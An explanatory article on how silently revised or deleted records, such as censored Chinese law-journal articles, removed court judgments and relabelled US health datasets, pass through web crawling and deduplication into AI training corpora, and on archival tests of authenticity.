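# Keeping Silently Revised Records out of AI Training Data

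## How training corpora are built and what makes a record authentic

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by processing a very large collection of text, called its training corpus. Most of a typical corpus comes from the public web, and much of the rest comes from scientific papers, computer code and encyclopedias. Much of this material consists of records, which are documents that somebody made or received during an activity and kept as evidence of it. Here the term also covers published articles, datasets and reference entries.

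The publisher of a record, or the archive that holds it, can usually change or remove it after publication. A change made with neither a visible notice nor a log entry is a silent revision. A developer who later copies the page gets the new text, often under the old date, and can't tell from the page that there was an earlier version.

Archivists call a record authentic if it is what it purports to be and nobody has tampered with it. A record can be authentic even if everything in it is wrong.

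### What counts as a silent revision

In a hypothetical example, a newspaper reports on its website on 4 March 2024 that a flood killed eleven people. In June an editor changes "eleven" to "seven" without adding a note or updating the March date, which makes the change a silent revision whether or not seven is correct.

If the editor had added a line giving the old figure and the date of the change, the result would be an announced correction. Ordinary updating applies to pages that readers expect to change, such as weather forecasts, or pages with a public edit history. New propaganda, such as a slanted article published by a government, may mislead readers but does not alter an existing record. Link loss happens when an address stops working because a domain lapsed or someone reorganised the site, without anyone deciding to remove the record. Deliberate removal also leads to an error page,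 so telling the two apart takes other evidence, such as whether neighbouring pages still work.

Silent revision takes three forms. Alteration changes the wording of a record that stays in place, as with the flood article. Removal takes the record away. Substitution puts a different document at the same address or under the same title.

### From the website to the stored capture

Few developers copy the whole web themselves. Many start from the archives of Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation. Its crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, gathered 2.16 billion pages for the October 2026 release. Each stored copy of a page is called a capture. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.14 billion pages for the August release, of which 0.7 billion came from addresses the crawler had never visited before. Roughly two thirds were return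 visits, which make it possible to compare versions of a page later.

If the crawler fetched the flood article in April and again in August, the archive holds one capture from before the change and one from after it. If the editor had made the change on 5 March, before the first visit, the archive would hold only the revised text. Captures can also be incomplete because Common Crawl cuts off very large pages. The limit has been 5 MiB since March 2025 and was 1 MiB before that.

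Little information is lost when a page is stored. *Navigating the WARC file format* (Merity, 2014) shows the stored record of a page from an Orlando radio station, which contains the web address, the time of capture to the second, the server's full reply and two hashes. The plain-text version of the archive, which many developers prefer because it is smaller, still has an address, a capture time and a hash for each page. But the publication date, if there is one, is somewhere in the text of the page.

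A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file and that changes if any bit of the file changes. In Merity's example, the SHA-1 method turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into a string that begins 2fd4e1c6. Changing "dog" to "cog" produces a string that begins de9f2c7f. An archive that stored the sentence with its hash can recompute the hash a year later and compare the two, which is called a fixity check. If the hashes match in full, the file has the same bits as before. A mismatch shows that something changed, but not what changed, who changed it, or whether the change matters.

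A fixity check covers only the time since somebody first computed the hash, so it can show that the April capture of the flood article is still intact but not what happened to the article in March. A web page's hash also changes with every new advertisement, so two different hashes for one address are weak evidence that anyone edited the article. An intruder who can replace both the file and the stored hash defeats the check, which is partly why preservation standards and trusted timestamps exist.

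### Extraction, filtering and training

A stored page is mostly code, menus and advertising, so developers use extraction software to pull out the main text. In *CuraWeb* (2026), a corpus built from twelve years of Common Crawl, this step removes headers and footers along with the advertisements. If a publisher prints corrections at the foot of the page, the software may remove the correction notice and keep the corrected article. The model would then learn from an article that had, in effect, been silently revised.

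Publication dates can also be lost during text extraction. *CORTEX* (2026) lists the pipelines behind four widely used corpora, FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC, as extracting no metadata from the page. Resiliparse, a widely used extraction tool, does not reliably recover publication dates, so the CORTEX developers added a second tool to get them. The corpus files may still include the page's address and capture time, but they include the author's name and publication date only if these appear in the extracted text.

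*Olmo 3* (2025) documents the next steps for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI and gives a document count at each stage. The developers began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases, ending in December 2024. Filters removed spam, non-English text, pages from blocklisted addresses, and documents that were too short, too long, or full of symbols or repetition, leaving 38.8 billion. None of these filters checks whether a text is the version its publisher first issued. The two flood articles differ by only one word, so they would almost certainly both pass or both fail.

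After deduplication, the removal of repeated text, developers decide how much of each kind of text to use. Olmo 3's developers turned a pool of 9.31 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) into a training mix of 5.93 trillion, and they repeated some documents that a classifier had rated highly. A revised article that is still in the pool at this stage may therefore appear several times in the mix. Developers normally train on the running text alone, so nothing ties the figure "seven" to a capture made in August.

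Different parts of one corpus can also date from different years. Olmo 3's web text runs to the end of 2024, while its separate copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023.

### Which version survives deduplication

Deduplication is the step that matters most for silent revision. Crawlers return to the same pages month after month, and deduplication removes the resulting copies because training on the same text repeatedly wastes computation.

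The simplest method compares hashes of the text and keeps one document for each hash. In *CuraWeb* it cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. It finds only identical copies, so both flood articles would remain. *Can Common Crawl reliably track persistent identifier (PID) use over time?* (2018) points out that the method keeps both documents even when they differ by a single spelling correction.

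Developers therefore also search for near-duplicates, usually with MinHash. This technique estimates the Jaccard similarity *J* of two documents, which is the number of text fragments they share divided by the total number of different fragments in the two. If the flood article has 600 words and the fragments are runs of five words, there are 596 fragments, and changing one word affects five of them. The two versions then share 591 of 601 different fragments, so *J* is 0.98.

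Comparing every pair of documents would take too long. MinHash instead computes *r* groups of *b* numbers for each document, so that any one number agrees between two documents with probability *J*. A group matches if all its numbers agree, and two documents are treated as duplicates if at least one group matches. The probability of detection is therefore 1 − (1 − *J*^*b*)^*r*.

*Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) gives *b* = 20 and *r* = 40. With those settings, the one-word change in the flood article is practically certain to produce a match. If the editor had instead cut a 100-word paragraph, *J* would fall to 0.82 and the chance of a match to about 53 percent. (The paper states 92.5 percent for a similarity of 0.9, but the formula gives that figure for 20 groups and 99.4 percent for 40.) The smallest edits are therefore the most likely to make the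 two versions match, so that deduplication keeps only one, while a heavy rewrite may leave both in the corpus.

When two versions matched, the Japanese corpus kept the more recent capture and deleted the older. *Olmo 3* did the same within each cluster of near-duplicates. *RedPajama* (2024), another open dataset, was deduplicated from the newest crawl to the oldest, so older crawls contributed fewer and fewer unique documents. There is a reasonable case for keeping the newest copy, since publishers often revise to fix mistakes. But the same rule applies when a publisher revises to hide something, and in either case the April capture with "eleven" is deleted.

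The developers of *CCAligned* (2019), a collection of web pages in many languages, kept the longest version found at each address. This favours the original if the reviser cut text and the revision if the reviser added some. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) explains that FineWeb's developers remove duplicates within each crawl but not across crawls. The researchers extracted 118 million state-media articles from FineWeb and calculate that deduplicating across the whole corpus would have left 58 million. Such a corpus can contain both versions of a revised page, one with "eleven" and one with "seven". *Dated Data* (2024) documents old and new versions of Wikipedia entries in training sets that had already been deduplicated. The old versions can make a model's knowledge older than its developer reports.

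Removing or replacing an article has different effects from altering it. If the newspaper deletes the flood article, no newer near-duplicate exists to displace the April capture, and a corpus that includes the April crawl may still contain it. A developer who begins with later crawls will not have the article. If the newspaper puts an unrelated article at the same address, the two texts do not resemble each other, so MinHash keeps both.

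Developers can keep this history. In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) processed 26 crawls of German academic websites made between 2012 and 2025. They reduced 786 million extracted web texts to 111 million unique ones, and for every text they kept the addresses, capture times and links to differing versions from the same address. They identified each document by a hash of its extracted text rather than of the whole page, so a new advertisement in the margin does not create a new version as long as the extractor removes it. They did most of this work on one large computer. Their source is far smaller than the 252.6 billion documents behind Olmo 3, but it shows that developers can keep a capture history without keeping every redundant copy.

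### Identity and integrity

Archivists faced a version of this problem when governments moved their files from paper to computers. InterPARES, an international research project that began in 1999 under Luciana Duranti of the University of British Columbia, worked out when an electronic record should be trusted. Its *Requirements for Assessing and Maintaining the Authenticity of Electronic Records* (2002) divides authenticity into two parts.

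A record's identity consists of the attributes that distinguish it from all others: the names of its author and addressee, its dates, the matter it concerns, its attachments, and its relation to other records of the same activity. A record has integrity if it is complete and unaltered in every essential respect. Under the InterPARES definition, it keeps its integrity as long as the message it has to convey remains the same, even if the bits do not. An authentic copy of an email may therefore be plain text with the sender, recipients and date, while a copy of a map has to keep the map's colours.

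The reason for this tolerance is practical. MacNeil explains in *Providing Grounds for Trust II* that a computer stores bits and has to rebuild the readable record from them with software each time someone opens it. Software and file formats change over decades, so an archive that never let the bits change would end up with files nobody could open. Unbroken custody, the traditional guarantee for paper, is therefore not enough. The InterPARES researchers replaced it with a "chain of preservation", which also covers how the record is stored, retrieved and displayed.

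A file's hash can thus change while the record keeps its integrity. Converting the flood article from a web page to plain text changes nearly everything in the file, and therefore its hash, but leaves the report of the flood whole. Replacing "eleven" with "seven" changes only a few bytes, yet it destroys the record's integrity. Text extraction for a training corpus mostly damages a record's identity, because it keeps the words but often drops the byline and date.

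### Presumption and verification

An archivist can accept a record as authentic on two grounds. One is a presumption of authenticity, which the archivist infers from how the creator made and kept the record. InterPARES lists eight benchmark requirements for this presumption, which is stronger the more of them the creator meets and the more fully the creator meets them. The table applies the requirements to the April capture of the flood article, assuming the newspaper runs an ordinary website.

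| Benchmark requirement | The crawled article |
|---|---|
| A.1 Facts of identity and integrity, stated and linked to the record | Partly met: byline and date on the page, address and time in the capture; no list of changes and no link to related newsroom files |
| A.2 Defined and enforced rights to create, change and destroy records | Unknown: the newspaper may restrict editing, but no evidence of it comes with the page |
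| A.3 Procedures against loss and corruption | Unknown before the capture; the hash permits checks afterwards |
| A.4 Procedures against decaying media and changing technology | Unknown before the capture; a standard file format helps afterwards |
| A.5 Established forms for each type of record | Probably met: headline, byline, date and body follow the newspaper's usual pattern |
| A.6 Rules for certifying records, where the law or the organisation needs them | Usually does not arise for news |
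| A.7 A designated authoritative copy where several exist | Not met: print, web and syndicated versions may differ, and the capture does not identify the official one |
| A.8 Supporting documentation that accompanies records out of the active system | Not met: the crawler takes the page and nothing else |

This is a weak basis for presuming that a record is authentic. Like newspapers, most large administrative systems did badly. Duranti (2001), in *The Long-Term Preservation of Authentic Electronic Records*, reported that most of the government databases in the case studies could not be used for accountability, because their contents changed so freely that they held data but no fixed records.

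A system's controls on editing protect the records inside it, but InterPARES's *Principles and Criteria* warns that control is at risk as soon as a record leaves that system, as happens in a crawl. The same document defines a trusted custodian as one with no reason to alter the records or to let others alter them. A newspaper that keeps its own articles, or a ministry that keeps its own statistics, often has a reason to alter them.

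Where the presumption is weak, the archivist verifies the record by closely examining it and outside evidence about it. The methods on the InterPARES list include comparing the record with copies preserved elsewhere and with registers of incoming and outgoing records, studying audit trails, analyzing the text, forensically analyzing the medium or script, and obtaining testimony from a trusted third party. For the flood article, the audit trail is the edit log in the newspaper's publishing software, which the newspaper controls. Textual analysis might catch a careless reviser, for example if an article dated March mentions an inquiry that opened in May. The most useful evidence is a copy held by someone the newspaper does not control, such as a library with the printed edition.

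A digital signature can confirm who sent a file and that the file did not change in transit. But InterPARES treats it as support for a declaration made at one moment, and not enough to establish a record's identity and integrity over the long term. For example, a newspaper could put a valid signature on the "seven" version in June.

Archivists designed verification for individual records and series of files. A developer with billions of documents cannot verify each one this way, so it has to rely on a presumption of authenticity for most of the corpus and choose where closer examination is worthwhile.

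### Authentic falsehoods and inauthentic truths

Duranti separates a record's authenticity, its trustworthiness as a record, from its reliability, its trustworthiness as a statement of fact. Whoever creates the record is responsible for its reliability, and an archive cannot later make an unreliable record reliable. Duranti (2025), in *AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives*, still lists the two separately and adds accuracy (the correctness of the details) and usability.

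The flood article illustrates both mismatches. Suppose a later count of death certificates establishes that seven people died. The April capture, which says "eleven", is then an authentic falsehood, because it is what the newspaper told its readers on 4 March, but the figure is wrong. The August capture is an inauthentic truth, because its figure is correct, but it is presented as the article of 4 March and is not. Anyone who relied on it to find out what the public knew in the first week of the flood, or whether the newspaper had exaggerated, would get the wrong answer.

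A developer who wants a model to give the right number of deaths may well prefer the August text. An authenticity check can prevent that text from passing as evidence of what the newspaper published in March, but it cannot settle whether developers should select text for its truth, which is a question about filtering.

### The dispute over provenance

Provenance is the history of where a record came from, who has held it and what they did to it. French and Dutch archivists developed the modern principle in the nineteenth century. They kept each creator's records separate from everyone else's and in the order the creator had given them, because a letter's place in its file helps show what the letter was for. On this view, the archivist is a neutral guardian. The InterPARES requirements, which emphasize authors, dates and the links between records, belong largely to this tradition.

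Many archivists have since rejected the idea of neutrality. Verne Harris, writing about the government archives of apartheid South Africa, described what reaches researchers as "a sliver of a sliver of a sliver". Officials never recorded most of what happened and destroyed part of what they did record, and archivists kept only a selection of the rest. Terry Cook argued that archivists shape a society's memory when they choose and describe records, whether or not they admit it. Others have objected to the search for a single creator, because the people a record describes and those who later held or translated it also have a part in its history.

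Some archival scholars now extend this argument to AI. They see a training corpus as another partial and political remnant, reduced by both social circumstances and engineers' decisions. They object that AI developers treat provenance mainly as a legal matter of finding the rights holder, and that a standard form listing sources solves little unless somebody has the training and time to interpret it. The two fields have exchanged ideas for some years. The University of Pittsburgh's *New Open-Access Article* (2026) summarises work by Frances Corry, who traces how archival theory influenced the way AI researchers document their datasets and asks whether archives could now learn from those practices.

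Li and colleagues found that, among state-media pages in English web crawls, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. They attribute the last steep rise, which began in late 2024, to publishers blocking crawlers. Pages from editorially independent public broadcasters fell several-fold, while pages from controlled outlets changed far less. These figures apply the 2025 classification of outlets to every year, but with the 2022 classification the share still rises from 33 to 82 percent. This shift did not require anyone to alter an article, so a fixity check on every page would not have detected it.

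The critics' argument is strongest against anyone who takes a clean chain of custody as proof that a corpus represents the world fairly. It is much weaker against the narrower use of provenance, which is to establish what was originally published. There is a correct answer to which figure the newspaper printed on 4 March, however partial the archive around it. The people whom an official account leaves out may also have the most to lose if nobody can show that the account has changed.

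## Articles removed from digitised Chinese law journals

In the 1950s two academic journals, *Political-Legal Research* and *Law Science*, dominated legal scholarship in the People's Republic of China. Few libraries elsewhere own complete print runs, so most researchers now read the journals through Chinese subscription databases. In his 2019 article *Peering down the Memory Hole*, published in the *American Historical Review*, the historian Glenn Tiffert reported that two of these databases lacked 63 articles that the journals had printed between 1956 and 1958. The sites carried no notice that anything was missing.

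Tiffert found the gaps by accident. According to a post by Graeme Smith for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tiffert was about to throw away his paper copies because his library paid for the digital versions. On a hunch, he checked first and found that something was wrong. He then compared the printed issues of both journals with the digital record.

One of the databases was China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), which has ties to Tsinghua University. It is the country's largest academic database, and *Digital Publishing and the New Academic Ecosystem* puts its holdings at more than 280 million articles. The other was the National Social Sciences Database, which the Chinese government sponsors. According to *China's Cover-Up*, a History News Network excerpt from a *Foreign Affairs* essay, the same 63 articles were missing from both databases, which had long offered them.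 Tiffert could not establish when they vanished.

The law professor Rebecca Tushnet, who reviewed the study for Jotwell in 2020, puts the loss at more than 8 percent of the articles from those three years and 11 percent of the pages. The missing articles were therefore roughly a quarter to two fifths longer than the rest on average. Many were lead articles, and Pomfret reports in *China’s odious manipulation of history is infecting the West* (2017) that some issues had lost all of theirs.

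### The authors and arguments that disappeared

Chinese politics changed sharply during these three years. In the Hundred Flowers Movement, Mao Zedong encouraged people to criticise the Communist Party openly. In the Anti-Rightist Campaign that followed in 1957, the party labelled more than half a million people "rightists".

The law journals changed in the same way. At first they published debates about whether courts should be independent and presume the accused innocent, whether law stands above politics and class, and whether a socialist state could inherit law from the order it had replaced. Then they abruptly began publishing denunciations of these ideas and the people who sympathised with them.

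According to Tushnet, the databases were missing most of one side of this debate. If an author had absorbed Western influences and later clashed with the party line, that author's articles were almost always gone. The legal scholar Yang Zhaolong (1904–1979) had more articles removed than anyone else. beSpacific's *On The Fragility of Our Knowledge Base*, which reproduces a summary from JSTOR Daily, notes that he had been sentenced to twelve years in prison.

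The deletions also appear to include some of the denunciations. "Rightist elements", a label used in them, seems to have made an article more likely to be removed, as "rule of law" did. Tiffert argues that the party finds both the arguments and the persecution of the people who made them embarrassing, which would explain why texts that took the party's side were removed too.

### Why subscribers could not see the gaps

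The online contents lists did not mark the missing articles. One platform displayed page numbers, so a reader could have suspected a gap if, for example, one article ended on page 12 and the next began on page 21. The other platform left out page numbers. Hiding the gaps may have taken no extra work, because if a platform builds its contents list from the articles it currently holds, deleting an article also deletes its entry.

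Deleting something from a central database removes it for every subscriber in the world and leaves no visible damage, whereas removing it from print is much more conspicuous. *Compromising the Knowledge Economy* (Tiffert, 2020) describes how Chinese personnel at a 2014 conference in Portugal, acting on a vice minister's instructions, tore out the programme pages that mentioned sponsorship from Taiwan. Anyone holding one of those copies could see that pages had been torn out.

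The articles that remain may be word for word what the journals printed. Each could pass a fixity check, and an archivist who examined them one by one would have no reason to doubt their authenticity. But the journal issue has lost its integrity because it is no longer complete. A developer can detect this only with a list of each issue's original contents from another source.

The case also differs from the better-known dispute over *The China Quarterly*. In 2017 Cambridge University Press blocked about 315 of that journal's articles and book reviews for users in China, then restored them after academics protested. Springer Nature was still withholding more than a thousand of its titles from Chinese subscribers in 2020. In both cases a developer outside China could still get the full text from the publisher, whereas the version of the two law journals sold everywhere was incomplete.

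### Predicting which articles were missing

Tiffert also developed an algorithm to pick out the articles that a censor would target, and he reported a success rate of 95 percent. If that is the share of the 63 missing articles that the algorithm found, the deletions followed a very regular pattern. If it is the share of all articles that the algorithm classified correctly, the algorithm did only a little better than a program that labelled every article "keep". Such a program would be right about 92 percent of the time, because only about 8 percent of the articles had disappeared.

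The stronger evidence comes from reading the missing articles, which are strikingly uniform in their authors and topics. Smith describes the selection as far more fine-grained than the keyword search that produced the *China Quarterly* list. The algorithm shows that a censor could automate much of this work, and Tiffert warned in 2020 that AI would make such campaigns possible on a colossal scale.

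### Testing the innocent explanations

Neither Tushnet nor Pomfret reports any explanation from the two platforms, though Chinese officials and state media defended the restrictions on Cambridge. Made in China Journal's *Beijing Attempts to Censor Foreign Academic Publications* (2017) quotes the official position that all imported publications "must adhere to Chinese laws and regulations", and the state-run *Global Times* wrote that Western institutions that disliked the Chinese way could stop engaging with China. These statements concern foreign journals entering China and do not explain the removal of Chinese articles from Chinese databases that foreign libraries pay for.

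Articles can go missing for several innocent reasons. A platform with an incomplete print run would lack whole issues, not just their lead articles. Poor scans would affect articles on any subject, and in this case both platforms had already offered usable copies.

Copyright is a better explanation for the removals, because a claim can affect a single author. Yang's heirs, for example, could in principle have withdrawn his work. But it would be an odd coincidence if the claims mainly affected authors who had held similar views and suffered in the same campaign.

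Copyright helps explain why the articles are still missing. American law protects these foreign works for 95 years from publication, so an article from 1957 remains under copyright until the end of 2052, and a library that posted the missing texts might fear a lawsuit. Tushnet thinks the American fair use doctrine would clearly allow a searchable database with short extracts, and would probably allow full access to the censored articles too.

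Both databases lack the same 63 articles, but one could have copied its files from the other, which weakens the overlap as evidence of deliberate removal. Copying would not explain which authors and topics are missing, though. Statisticians describe data as "missing not at random" when the chance that an item is missing depends on its content. Messingschlager (2026), in *Conditional Access and Epistemic Resilience in European China Studies*, applies this idea to Chinese sources generally, and the law journals fit it well. The pattern is good evidence that someone selected the articles by content, but it does not identify who. The authorities could have ordered the removals, or the platforms could have made them out of caution.

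Tiffert found bigger gaps in other legal journals, but they are harder to interpret. The digital version of *Studies in Law* lacked 87 percent of its pages for 1978 and 1979, when China was rebuilding its legal system. Entire issues of *People's Judicature*, the official publication of the courts, were missing. The timing of the gap in *Studies in Law* is suspicious, but incomplete holdings could produce such losses.

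There is also some evidence that articles were altered. Timothy Cheek, a historian at the University of British Columbia, noted censorship within articles by the scholar Yu Jianrong in the journal *Strategy & Management*, as well as the removal of whole articles. Comparing only the titles would not reveal changes within articles.

### What a model would learn from the digital version

Nobody has trained one model on the complete journals and another on the digital version, so what follows is inference.

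Suppose that 60 articles defended ideas such as judicial independence and another 60 attacked them. If 50 of the 63 missing articles were defences and 13 were attacks, 10 defences and 47 attacks would remain. Losing about 8 percent of the collection would have turned an even split into a ratio of nearly five to one against these ideas. The real proportions may differ, but removing a small part of a collection can remove a very large share of its articles on one question.

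A model trained on what remained would probably describe judicial independence as a fringe error that Chinese jurists rejected, even though the journals had published its defenders' work as lead articles. It would have little information about Yang Zhaolong. It might also understate the harshness of the turn of 1957, because some of the denunciations are missing too. Its answers could be consistent with every document in its training corpus and still be wrong about what the journals had published.

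A general-purpose model also learns from other sources, including foreign scholarship on the period and discussions of Tiffert's findings. Subscription databases probably contribute little to open web crawls. The risk is greater for a developer who licenses a Chinese academic collection to build a specialised legal or historical model, and for details that few other sources mention. Researchers have measured the influence of Chinese state media on models, but state media adds large numbers of new texts, so the results do not apply directly to a few dozen missing articles.

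### Judgments removed from the public court database

China's courts have removed records from a much larger collection. In 2014 the Supreme People's Court ordered courts to publish most of their decisions on the website China Judgements Online, which held 141 million by June 2023. Liebman, Stern and colleagues, in *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts* (2023), had their own copy of all 42 million cases made public between January 2014 and early September 2018. They used it to study which criminal cases had since disappeared from the site, and found hundreds of thousands of removals.

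That is about 1 percent of their dataset, and a larger share of the criminal cases. The researchers describe a "sensitivity contagion", in which a few sensitive cases lead officials to remove every case involving a certain type of crime, even though most are routine. A model trained on the later version of the site could therefore have almost no evidence that such crimes come before Chinese courts.

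More explanations are available for missing court decisions than for missing law journal articles. The Supreme People's Court's rules keep state secrets, divorces and mediated civil cases off the judgments site, along with "other cases not suitable for publication". The rules cover removal only for decisions that contain an error, which a court may take down and replace with a corrected version. Courts also seem to remove cases to protect litigants' privacy, and some companies offer to get a judgment taken down for a fee.

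Any single missing judgment may therefore have an ordinary explanation. But complaints from individual litigants would not normally lead to the removal of judgments for a whole category of crime. Liebman and colleagues think several concerns overlapped, often in an ad hoc way: the image of the courts at home and abroad, relations with other parts of the state, embarrassment about social problems and fear of copycat crimes. Press reports had described the removals more simply, mostly as an effort to avoid foreign scrutiny.

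When a Chinese court decides not to publish a case, it must post the case number and its reason. Liebman and colleagues found that only one provincial high court, in Jilin, had done so consistently. If courts kept a similar public list of judgments taken down later, the removals would be visible, and developers could at least count the missing judgments.

Courts have also posted fewer new judgments, down from more than 77,000 a day over three months in 2020 to about 5,000 a day in June 2023. This leaves less material from recent years for anyone building a corpus from the site, but it is not silent revision, because never publishing a judgment does not change a public record.

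### Restricted access to CNKI and the value of print

Tiffert and the court researchers all needed access to the current digital collection and an older copy to compare with it. That access became harder to get in April 2023. According to Messingschlager, the California Digital Library announced that some CNKI resources would be temporarily unavailable, and cited a government audit of the platform. Access had reportedly returned by April 2024.

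The audit explanation has some support. Sixth Tone's *Can China's JSTOR Bounce Back?* reports that China's internet regulator fined CNKI 50 million yuan (about $6.8 million) in September 2023 for illegally collecting users' personal information. But a privacy investigation does not obviously require a platform to shut out foreign libraries. An opinion piece in UnHerd describes another justification from the Chinese side, that the limits were retaliation for the trouble Chinese researchers had getting into Western databases. Its author calls this disingenuous, since Chinese historians can still use collections such as the UK National Archives.

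Whatever the reason, subscribers knew about the suspension because the library announced it. But if CNKI changed anything in the closed collections during those months, foreign readers could discover it only by comparing the restored version with a copy saved earlier.

Printed issues of *Law Science* make useful reference copies because the publisher could not easily recall or change them all once they had gone to libraries and subscribers. Comparing their contents pages with the digitised version is enough to reveal missing articles. With more than 8 percent of articles missing, a check of a few dozen randomly chosen titles would probably have found a gap. Finding altered wording requires comparing the full text.

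Print has limits as well. Tiffert could use the printed journals to identify which articles were missing, but not when they were removed, which dated captures of the databases might have shown. The courts published their judgments online, so the researchers had to use their own download instead of a printed edition. Printed journals are also useful only if somebody keeps them. Libraries short of money and space have been moving away from physical collections, and Smith asks librarians to pause before pulping old Chinese journals, because theirs may be the only copies left.

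Tiffert proposes that libraries use their position as customers to demand that database companies disclose every omission and modification, and offer unredacted collections on servers beyond the reach of censors. A developer who licenses an archive for training could ask for the same terms. The server's location matters because a search for sensitive terms in the online archive of the party's official newspaper can return different results depending on whether the vendor hosts the archive inside or outside China.

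## Unlogged changes to US government health datasets

In early 2025, US agencies changed words in health datasets that stayed online, usually without noting the change. *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government* (Freilich and Kesselheim, 2025) compared 232 federal health datasets with older copies and found substantial changes in 114. In 106 of these, an agency had replaced "gender" with "sex". Only 15 of the 114 changed datasets had a log entry or any other sign of the change.

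Janet Freilich, a law professor at Boston University, and Aaron Kesselheim, a professor of medicine at Harvard, published their study in the medical journal *The Lancet* on 3 July 2025. They suspect that the agencies were complying with Executive Order 14168, which President Donald Trump signed on 20 January 2025. It directs agencies to remove messages that "promote or otherwise inculcate gender ideology". When the study appeared, the agencies had neither confirmed nor explained the changes to the datasets.

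### How the researchers found the changes

Federal agencies must keep public lists of their datasets, which Data.gov, the government's central catalogue, regularly collects. *Secret changes to major U.S. health datasets raise alarms* (Dolan, 2025) describes how researchers took from these lists every entry with a modification date between 20 January and 25 March 2025 from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), its parent the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and the Department of Veterans Affairs. They then removed duplicates and datasets that agencies refresh at least once a month, which left 232.

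For each dataset, the researchers found a copy from before 20 January, usually in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, a public web archive. They used Microsoft Word's comparison tool to highlight every difference in wording and judged by hand which differences mattered. They then checked the change log on each dataset's web page.

According to the breakdown quoted in *July 3 Article in the Lancet* (Mather, 2025), the agencies had changed the classification of the data, such as column headings, in 89 datasets, and descriptions or tags in the other 25. Some edits changed terms other than "gender". *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows* (The Journalist's Resource) reports that "social determinants of health" became "non medical factors" in four datasets.

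The 49 percent figure covers only datasets with a recent modification date and an archived copy, so it is not an estimate for all federal data. The study would have missed any dataset that an agency changed without updating its modification date. The researchers also could not examine earlier periods, so the rate of unlogged changes before 2025 is unknown.

About 4 percent of the changes dated from late January and 72 percent from March. A catalogue entry shows only the latest modification date, so a dataset that an agency edited in February and again in March would count as a March change. The figures may therefore overstate how much the pace of changes increased.

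The study's biggest limitation is that the researchers compared words and did not check numbers, so it provides no evidence about whether agencies altered any figures.

### The veterans' table

One of the altered datasets is a table of how many veterans used the Department of Veterans Affairs' services in the 2021 fiscal year. The department published it in 2022 and did not change it for more than two years. On 5 March 2025, someone renamed the column "Gender" to "Sex" and did the same in the title and description. The modification date on the site changed, but the change log still showed "No changes have been archived yet" and remained empty on 1 May.

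The matching Data.gov entry appears to be the Department of Veterans Affairs' *FY 2021 Total Number of Veterans, Veteran VA Users* (2022). Data.gov created the entry in December 2022, and its web address still contains "by-gende", a cut-off piece of the old title. But the entry says the department first published the data on 6 March 2025. The publishing software may have reset this date when somebody saved the new version. A developer who relied on the date would mistake the revised table for the original and have no reason to search for an earlier version.

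The new wording has also spread to Baselight, a data platform outside the government, which carries a copy of the Department of Veterans Affairs table with "sex" among its tags and 6 March 2025 as the date of the last update. The versions on the department's site, Data.gov and Baselight all come from the department, so a developer who finds the same label on all three has no independent confirmation of it.

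### What the new label changes

Sex usually refers to a person's biological characteristics, and gender to social roles and identity. Most people, but not all, would give the same answer to a question about either.

Suppose a survey asked 1,000 people their gender in 2021, and 520 answered "woman", 470 "man" and 10 something else. If asked their sex at birth, 526 of them would have answered "female" and 474 "male". If the agency renames the column "sex" in 2025, the table will show 520 female, 470 male and 10 people who are neither. The figures are unchanged from those first published, but all three are wrong as counts of sex. A researcher who compared the table with a later survey that asked about sex and counted 526 females would see an increase of six that never happened.

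The error is small in a table of the whole population but matters much more to someone studying transgender patients, who could conclude from the new label that the survey never asked about gender.

The new label may also be the better one. Agencies have often used "gender" loosely for a column that contained sex, and a quarter of the altered datasets had used both words for the same data, so the switch made their wording more consistent. A label corrected this way is an inauthentic truth, like the August version of the flood article.

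An outsider cannot tell which case applies to the veterans' table. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the Veterans Health Administration, the department's medical arm, records sex assigned at birth and current gender identity separately, so the figures could have come from either field. According to the current description, the table leaves out 1,458 users of the department's services "whose sex is missing". If the original sentence said "gender", the department has changed its account of which information it lacked.

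Deduplication could remove evidence of the change from a training corpus. The title and description total about 220 words and use "sex" four times. If all four once read "gender", the two versions have a Jaccard similarity of roughly 0.84. The MinHash settings of the Japanese corpus would flag them as duplicates about 70 percent of the time, and a developer who keeps the newest copy would then keep only the version that says "sex". If they were not flagged, both versions would stay in the corpus, with nothing to show that they describe the same figures.

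### Datasets that the CDC removed and restored

The CDC began by taking whole datasets offline. Freilich, Price and Kesselheim (2025), in *Disappearing Data at the U.S. Federal Government*, found that the number of datasets on the CDC's site fell 13 percent, from 1,519 to 1,316, between 21 January and 11 February 2025.

Some removed datasets came back quickly, though not always in their old form. A dataset on deaths from heart disease in each county disappeared on 31 January and returned on 10 February with "sex" in place of "gender". Anyone who checked only whether the dataset was online again would have missed the change. The Social Vulnerability Index, which helps predict which communities a natural disaster would hit hardest, also disappeared on 31 January, and the CDC restored it only after a court order.

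The order came from a lawsuit by Doctors for America, a group of physicians and medical trainees. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management* gives the history. On 29 January the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce, told agencies to take down public material that promoted "gender ideology". Staff had two days or less to comply. Doctors for America sued on 4 February. On 11 February Judge John D. Bates gave the health agencies until the end of the day to restore the pages and datasets named in the suit.

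In July 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) vacated the January memo, and Bates ordered the agencies to restore the material the plaintiffs relied on to its 29 January version. OR Manager (2025) reported at the end of July that the government had restored 67 of 212 listed pages and that some others were still missing or incomplete. The Clearinghouse puts the final list at 222 pages. The government did not appeal, and it filed its last compliance report on 12 December 2025.

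The judgment covered only the material on the plaintiffs' list, and the Department of Veterans Affairs was not a defendant, so the judgment did not undo the changes that Freilich and Kesselheim had found across the government.

### Federal pages and datasets through late 2026

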